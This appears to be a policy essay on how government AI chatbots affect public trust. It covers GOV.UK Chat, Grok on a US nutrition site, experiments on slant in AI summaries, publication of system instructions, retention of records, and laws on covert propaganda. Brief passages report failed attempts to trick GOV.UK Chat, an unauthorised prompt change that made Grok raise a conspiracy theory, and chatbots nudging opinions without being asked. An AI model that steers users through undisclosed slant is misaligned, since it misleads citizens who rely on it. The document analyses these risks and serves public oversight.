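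Some public bodies send citizens to a chatbot they do not run. In February 2026 the American government's website on its new dietary guidelines invited visitors to ask Grok questions. The link led to the standard public version, and officials did not answer questions about its safeguards, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump's nutrition website directs users to Elon Musk's Grok* (2026). Mullin (2026), in *RFK Jr. Says Americans Need More Protein*, found that some of Grok's answers contradicted the guidelines the site was promoting. Grok was therefore not simply repeating the official line, but visitors could not tell whose advice they were getting.

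Officials also use AI to write to the public, and citizens see only the result. Nextgov/FCW reports that the American health department uses Grok to manage its social media posts and prepare communication materials. *GovChat*, a study of 3,216 chatbot conversations from 15 American state and local governments, classified 319 as work on public outreach. About 19% of the chatbots' legal citations were wrong. Officials may catch such errors before anyone outside government sees them, but the conversations do not show how often.

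### What people expect of government AI

Most people do not expect much. In its late-2025 survey the OECD asked how confident people were that government agencies would meet six expectations when they used AI:

| Expectation | Share who were confident |
|---|---|
| Services better suited to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Human oversight of critical decisions | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
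| Openness about how and where government uses AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

*Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (OECD, 2026) reports that on average 35% of respondents were not confident about any of the six. The OECD calls this group "very skeptical", which is too strong. Only scores of at least 6 out of 10 counted as confident, so the group includes people who gave a neutral 5 to every question or said they did not know. Neutral and "don't know" answers made up as much as a quarter of responses. Many people seem to have no settled opinion yet, so their first experience of an adviser could matter a good deal.

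People who trust their government tend to be more optimistic about its use of AI, but high-trust countries are not consistently more optimistic than others. Estonia, Norway and the United Kingdom are among the countries where more than 40% of people expected none of six possible benefits. But low confidence may not keep people from using a chatbot. In *When citizens meet the chatbot*, Alishani and Homburg (2025) asked Estonians to react to descriptions of government chatbots. People who thought a chatbot was useful, or who trusted technology, were more willing to use it. Neither trust in government nor how well the chatbot could explain itself was related to willingness.

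If the Estonian result holds elsewhere, a ministry could lose a great deal of trust without a noticeable drop in the number of people using its adviser. O'Neill's preference for judging trust by behaviour would then be hard to apply, since people might consult a chatbot for convenience while believing little of what it tells them. However, Estonians are more used to dealing with the state online than most people are, and the experiment measured what people said they would do rather than what they did.

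*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,198 British adults each read three short descriptions of how the state handles taxes, welfare claims and bail decisions. Some descriptions had human officials doing the work, and others had AI doing it and explained its advantages. Trust in government was 3.7 on a seven-point scale after the AI version and 3.2 after the human version. But people who read the AI version also felt more strongly that they were losing control over government decisions, by about a third of a point.

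Other participants read the same advantages and then a paragraph about one of three risks: that officials would come to depend on AI, that citizens could not effectively challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them. Whichever risk they read about, trust fell below the level for human officials, and the sense of lost control rose from 4.1 to about 5.4. About two-thirds of them wanted the state to use less AI.

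The gain in trust may be smaller than it looks, because the description of human officials mentioned no advantages, and reading that a service is about to improve could raise trust whatever the method. Wuttke and colleagues also described systems that handle cases, and people may worry less about a chatbot that only explains the rules. Even so, the result suggests that if a government wins support for its AI advisers by publicising only their benefits, citizens who later learn of the drawbacks could end up trusting it less than if it had kept to human officials.

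### Persuasion that nobody ordered

An AI adviser can change opinions even if nobody has instructed it to. When a language model summarises a subject, patterns learned in training determine what it mentions, what it puts first and which words it uses. If those patterns favour one side, the summary will too, even if every sentence in it is true.

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested this at Yale with 1,912 Americans. Each participant read about the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led to the first ethnic studies departments. The texts came from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o, which the researchers had asked for a plain, liberal or conservative summary. All the summaries were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions on related subjects, such as whether strikes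 are appropriate, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Text | Average opinion afterwards |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, plain summary | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, liberal summary | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o, conservative summary | 3.36 |

The plain summary moved readers a tenth of a point from the Wikipedia result, about half as far as the deliberately liberal one did. That shift was too small to detect among liberal, moderate or conservative readers separately. Wikipedia isn't perfectly neutral either, so the experiment shows that the two sources lean differently but not which is closer to the middle. Karell, the senior author, calls the effects modest but thinks they "could compound" for people who often ask chatbots for facts (in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*), which nobody has tested.

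The same thing can happen with non-political subjects. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the review itself, because the summaries made the reviews sound more positive. A chatbot that summarised a pension reform in the same way would help the pensions ministry without being asked to.

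GOV.UK Chat should be less prone to this than a general chatbot because it has instructions to use only official guidance. But that guidance has its own slant, because departments write it to explain their policies and seldom include the case against them. The weights used to rank documents could also tilt an answer, though the Government Digital Service chose them to favour current and relevant pages.

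An AI adviser's unintended slant is not a persuasion campaign, because there is no organised effort behind it. It starts to look like one if a ministry measures the slant, likes the result and leaves it alone. This gives public bodies a bad incentive not to test, since a body that never tests its adviser can truthfully say it knows of no slant. Officials could test cheaply by asking the adviser a few hundred questions on disputed subjects and having people of different political views rate the answers without knowing who wrote them.

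### Whether a service chatbot may argue for policy

A government AI adviser's effect on trust will depend on its slant, whether it argues for policies, who can read its instructions, who keeps its records, how it admits mistakes, and who may change it after an election.

The British service avoids argument by screening out political rhetoric, following an older rule that civil servants' publicity should be objective and explanatory, not biased or polemical. The evidence on persuasion also favours keeping argument out of a service chatbot. People use one to find a date or a form and seldom notice a hidden purpose, so the government would be persuading them when they were least prepared for it. Disclosing the intent to persuade at the start would make it less effective, but could also drive some people away before they got their answer.

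A lie does more damage when the whole government uses one chatbot. In the extended reputation model, a lie by one ministry destroyed much of another's credibility when citizens thought there was an even chance that the same people ran both. With a single chatbot, they can be nearly certain that the same people run everything. If they discovered that it had lied about tax, they would lose almost as much trust in its answers about vaccines as in its answers about tax.

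One drawback of banning government chatbots from arguing for policy is that the line between explaining and arguing is hard to draw. Somebody who asks why the state pension age is rising deserves a reason, and the official reason is also the government's argument. Stating it as fact would be taking sides, but a chatbot could attribute it to the government and link to an independent source that covers the objections, such as a House of Commons Library briefing. GOV.UK Chat cannot do this at present because it uses only GOV.UK guidance. A ministry that wants to make its case could build a separate chatbot, state its purpose on the first screen, and let people decide whether to use it.

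### Whether the instructions are public

The British government publishes most of the code behind GOV.UK Chat but not the instructions that the language model receives. The Government Digital Service explains in *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025) that, in its tests, reading the instructions gave a significant advantage to anyone trying to make the chatbot misbehave. The instructions also contain inflammatory language, as examples of what the chatbot must not do, which could embarrass the service if quoted out of context.

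Publishing a chatbot's instructions on tone, subject matter and disputed policies need not make it unsafe. Anthropic publishes the main instructions for its own Claude apps, and xAI began publishing Grok's in 2025 after an unauthorised change had made the chatbot raise a racial conspiracy theory in unrelated conversations. Both have far more users than GOV.UK Chat. Security is still a real concern. People made 508 attempts to trick GOV.UK Chat into inappropriate answers during its two trials, and all of them failed, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The rules for detecting attacks could stay private.

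Britain also requires government departments to publish records of their algorithmic tools (Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government*, 2025). The record for GOV.UK Chat, written by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), names the model, its maker and the sources it draws on, and explains how staff check the answers and what happens to the data (DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*). It is far more informative than anything the American officials offered about Grok. But it dates from October 2025, describes a four-week test with at most 2,000 users, and doesn't show whether the model has instructions to favour a policy.

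A government that keeps its AI system's instructions secret could still give them in full to an outside auditor and publish a digital fingerprint of each version, a short code that is computed from the text and changes if anyone alters a word. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal the contents, but if the instructions became public years later, anyone could use it to check that they were the ones in force. Publishing the instructions would do little about a slant that came from training, which only testing can find.

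### Who keeps the records and who checks them

GOV.UK Chat stores questions and answers for 12 months and then deletes them, according to its privacy notice, Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat*. Clearing the history removes it from the user's phone but not from the server. Only members of the team that runs the chatbot can read the conversations. Another British government assistant, for businesses, keeps transcripts for 90 days, though overall analysis may be shared with the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament (*Privacy policy AI assistant trial*).

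Many discoveries take longer than that. Peru's government announced its investigation into forced sterilisation about four years after the worst period of the campaign, and the Pentagon Papers came out seven years after the events in the Gulf of Tonkin. An investigator who learned in 2029 of a slanted instruction from 2026 would find no conversations left to show how many people it reached.

People tell a benefits chatbot about debts, illnesses and broken marriages, so a state that stored every conversation for decades would give citizens a new reason to be wary. Keeping evidence and protecting privacy conflict less than they appear to, because the most useful evidence contains no personal data. A public body could permanently keep every version of the chatbot's instructions and of the settings that determine which documents it prioritises, along with the dates each was in use. It could also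 keep a random sample of conversations longer than the rest, with names and other identifying details removed, and let an outside auditor read it.

So far outsiders have found problems mostly by testing chatbots or requesting records. Journalists exposed the New York chatbot's unlawful advice by asking it questions. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* criticised the city's management of the wider MyCity project, which had cost $100 million by then, and its oversight of contractors. The conversations in *GovChat* came from requests under American public-records laws. British practice has been inconsistent. In March 2025 DSIT released its own minister's ChatGPT conversations to the magazine *New Scientist*, but it refused a request made the following month for ministers' chatbot records more generally (DSIT, *Records of interactions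 with ChatGPT*, 2025).

### How errors and bad news come out

The Government Digital Service openly acknowledges that its chatbot makes mistakes. *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) describes three screens shown to new users, one of which warns them of errors and encourages them to check answers against the linked guidance. The service has also published the chatbot's accuracy score, which rose from 76% in the earliest tests to 90%. Answers that fell short often did so because they covered only part of the question. Under the reputation model, publishing this score should protect some of the service's credibility when mistakes come to light.

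Users of GOV.UK Chat need a warning that it can be wrong because they bring their trust in the government to it. In early tests, some people overestimated the chatbot's accuracy because they trusted the GOV.UK name. After a redesign, just under 80% of participants understood that it could be wrong (Government Digital Service, *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat*, 2024). The GOV.UK Chat team describes errors as a limitation of all generative AI so that people do not blame this chatbot in particular.

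New York's officials responded to reports of unlawful advice by adding disclaimers and improving some answers, and the chatbot stayed online for almost two more years. A disclaimer warns users that answers may be wrong, but it doesn't admit a particular error. A city commissioner had said of chatbot errors that government could not afford to "lose that kind of trust even one time" (The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024)). If an AI adviser keeps a record of who received a wrong answer, it can write to those people directly, which a newspaper correction or poster campaign cannot do.

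The best evidence on admitting bad news comes from vaccine experiments. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports how more than 13,000 Americans and Danes responded to different descriptions of a Covid-19 vaccine. Some descriptions were vague, and others gave specific favourable or unfavourable facts. Disclosing the vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to take the vaccine, and it lowered trust and led more people to endorse conspiracy theories.

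A ministry facing an outbreak may care more about the drop in vaccine acceptance that candour causes than about the gain in trust, because it needs people vaccinated this month and will not benefit from the trust until later. The experiment measured both effects at once, so it could not test whether the extra trust makes people more willing to take the next vaccine, as it should. That is the main question still to answer, because if it does not, candour would lead to more deaths and improve only survey scores.

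*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Giving a numerical range around a figure, such as an unemployment count, lowered trust in the figure and its source only slightly. Saying in words that the figure might be higher or lower reduced trust more.

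Balanced messages also seem to earn more trust from the people whom official publicity usually fails to reach. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, gave British participants either a persuasive text or a balanced one about Covid-19 vaccines or nuclear power. People who began neutral or hostile found the balanced version more trustworthy. The two vaccine texts left people equally willing to be vaccinated. The persuasive text on nuclear power produced more support than the balanced one even though readers trusted it less, so a government that cares only about support has some reason to prefer persuasion.

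In Petersen's vaccine study, a frank description reflected well on the authorities who gave it, but participants in the study by Wuttke and colleagues lost trust when they read about the risks of government AI. The results probably differ because of who was speaking. In the AI study, the researchers described the risks, and nothing suggested that the government had been candid about them or planned to address them.

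### Who may change the instructions after an election

An elected government is entitled to change policy, and its public chatbot should explain the new rules. But the access needed to update the chatbot also lets a new government change how it treats the government's opponents, or whether it mentions an inconvenient statistic.

GOV.UK Chat handles changes to government guidance well. It draws on published guidance, which it refreshes continuously, so ministers change its answers by changing pages that everyone can read. Changes to its instructions leave no such public record. A useful rule would therefore let ministers rewrite the guidance freely but require a written, published request before anyone altered the instructions on tone or disputed subjects.

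In the United States, the instructions have become a partisan matter. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order against "woke" AI that requires federal agencies to buy language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma that models must not favour. The order contains one sound principle, that developers should not build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless users prompt those judgements or can readily see them. But because one side wrote the rule and used its opponents' ideas as the example of bias, the next administration has a reason to write its own.

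An alternative would be an independent custodian, like the statistics offices that decide for themselves when and how to publish figures. This would slow down changes, which is a problem when a chatbot gives dangerous advice and needs fixing within the hour, and it would let unelected officials decide what counts as neutral. It would also work only as long as the government respected the custodian's independence, as Argentina's statisticians found. Shoppers there could tell that the inflation figures were wrong, but few people would notice that a custodian had been replaced if the chatbot's answers changed only in emphasis.

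Suppliers can change an adviser too. The British team designed its chatbot to allow switches to newer models, and each model may have its own bias. Testing after every change of model would catch some of this. Britain already restricts government publicity in the weeks before elections. A similar freeze on changes to the chatbot's instructions would cover the riskiest period with very few drawbacks.

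### What the law already forbids

The most relevant rules are American and European, and each covers a different part of the problem. Since 1951, Congress's spending laws have banned the use of public money for publicity or propaganda that Congress has not authorised. The GAO interprets the ban as forbidding covert propaganda, so it ruled against the Medicare news films.

In January 2005 the GAO reached the same conclusion about ready-made television reports from the White House drug policy office. Later that year it ruled against the Education Department, which had paid the commentator Armstrong Williams to promote the president's education law without making sure his audience knew. In 2015 it found that the Environmental Protection Agency had broken the ban through social media. The agency had written a message supporting clean water and got 980 people to post it automatically from their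 own accounts, so their followers could not see who had written it.

An AI campaign run through invented accounts would break the ban in the same way, but a chatbot on a ministry's own website would not, even if its instructions were slanted. Enforcement is also weak. The GAO advises Congress and cannot punish an agency. The Justice Department, whose opinions the executive branch follows, disagreed with the GAO about the Medicare films.

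Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, sets rules for disclosing the use of AI. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Those who publish AI-made images or video that could pass for real must say so. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. A ministry's press release would nearly always be exempt.

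Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires labels that identify a system as AI, but it does not require disclosure that the system is meant to persuade. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, identity labels did not detectably reduce persuasion. The Act also bans AI that uses deceptive or manipulative techniques, but only where they distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A court seems unlikely to find such harm in a chatbot that praises a tax. Each member state also decides whether and to what extent its public authorities can be fined.

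The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, comes closer to an intent disclosure. Political advertisements must be labelled as such, with details of who paid for them and which election or law they concern. But the regulation exempts official information from public authorities unless it is both likely and designed to influence an election, a referendum or the making of a law. The regulation might cover a chatbot that argues for a bill before parliament, if the chatbot's answers count as advertising, which nobody has tested. It would probably not cover one that defends a tax parliament passed last year.

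| | American ban on covert propaganda | AI Act, Article 50 | EU political advertising regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts secretly run by a ministry | Forbidden | AI must identify itself | Covered if aimed at a vote or a law |
| Ministry chatbot secretly told to defend an existing tax | Allowed | Allowed with an identity label | Probably not covered |
| Ministry chatbot secretly told to win support for a bill | Probably allowed | Allowed with an identity label | Possibly needs a label |

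### A military campaign at home

The pandemic tested these rules in Canada. In April 2020, as the armed forces prepared to help with the response, the command responsible for military operations drew up a plan to influence Canadians. The plan borrowed methods the army had used in Afghanistan, and it aimed to shape what people heard about the pandemic, prevent civil disobedience and reinforce the government's health messages. No minister had requested or approved it. General Jonathan Vance, the chief of the defence staff, stopped it in early May.

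Vance asked a retired general, Daniel Gosselin, to investigate. Gosselin found that the commanders had believed they needed no higher authority and had dismissed the concerns of military colleagues. The public learned of the affair in September 2021, when David Pugliese of the *Ottawa Citizen* obtained the report. In a separate incident in the autumn of 2020, reservists practising similar skills in Nova Scotia forged a letter from the provincial government warning of wolves on the loose. Residents received the letter and thought it was real.

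Most Canadians probably shared the pandemic plan's purpose, which makes it a harder case than Peru or Japan. It was still a covert campaign wherever people could not tell that a message came from the military. American law would have covered that concealment, but the two European laws mostly would not have, because the plan did not depend on AI and sought obedience to health rules rather than influence over a vote or a law. Had the command used chatbots, Article 50 would have required telling Canadians that they were talking to a machine, but not that the machine worked for the military.

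Officers inside the armed forces stopped the plan within weeks, because enough people had to know about it for somebody to object. With a language model, the same command would have needed fewer people. Nobody measured how the plan's discovery affected trust.

### The case for persuading in an emergency

The Canadian officers had a serious argument, even though they had no authority. In an epidemic, people die because others were not persuaded in time. A government that gives only neutral answers leaves persuasion to less scrupulous people. Rumours also spread fastest when official sources are quiet, as Nishigaya warned in wartime Japan.

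Suppose, as an invented example, that a country of 10 million adults faces a disease that kills one in 200 unvaccinated people, and that a vaccine prevents nine in ten of those deaths. A misleading campaign that raises vaccination by 2 percentage points gets another 200,000 people vaccinated and saves about 900 lives. Suppose also that if people discovered the deception, vaccination would fall by 4 points in the next such epidemic, causing about 1,800 more deaths. The campaign would then do more harm than good only if there were a better than even chance that people would discover the deception and face another epidemic before they forgot it, and many officials would accept that risk.

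A government could also run an honest, signed campaign instead of deceiving people or staying silent. If that campaign raised vaccination by 1.5 points, it would save 675 lives, and the deception would save only 225 more. A one-in-eight chance of discovery followed by another epidemic would then be enough for the deception to cause more deaths than it prevented. An even smaller chance would be enough if distrust also spread to other services, as it did in Peru and Pakistan.

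The main question is how much persuasive power a government loses by being honest, and the experiments suggest that it varies. Openness about side effects reduced willingness to be vaccinated in Petersen's study, but in Kerr's a balanced text on vaccines worked as well as a persuasive one. Altay and colleagues tested a chatbot that gave accurate answers to common worries about the Covid-19 vaccines on about 700 people in France, where many distrusted them. After a few minutes with it, people were more favourable to the vaccines and more willing to have one. The chatbot was meant to encourage vaccination, but users could see this and chose the questions themselves.

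An emergency also leaves little time to write rules, and without them the Canadian command decided that it needed nobody's permission. A government could decide in advance who may approve a persuasive chatbot in a crisis. The same rules could require the chatbot to state its purpose and set a date for shutting it down and for an auditor to read its instructions and a sample of its conversations. Following them would delay a ministry by perhaps a day, which can matter early in an epidemic.
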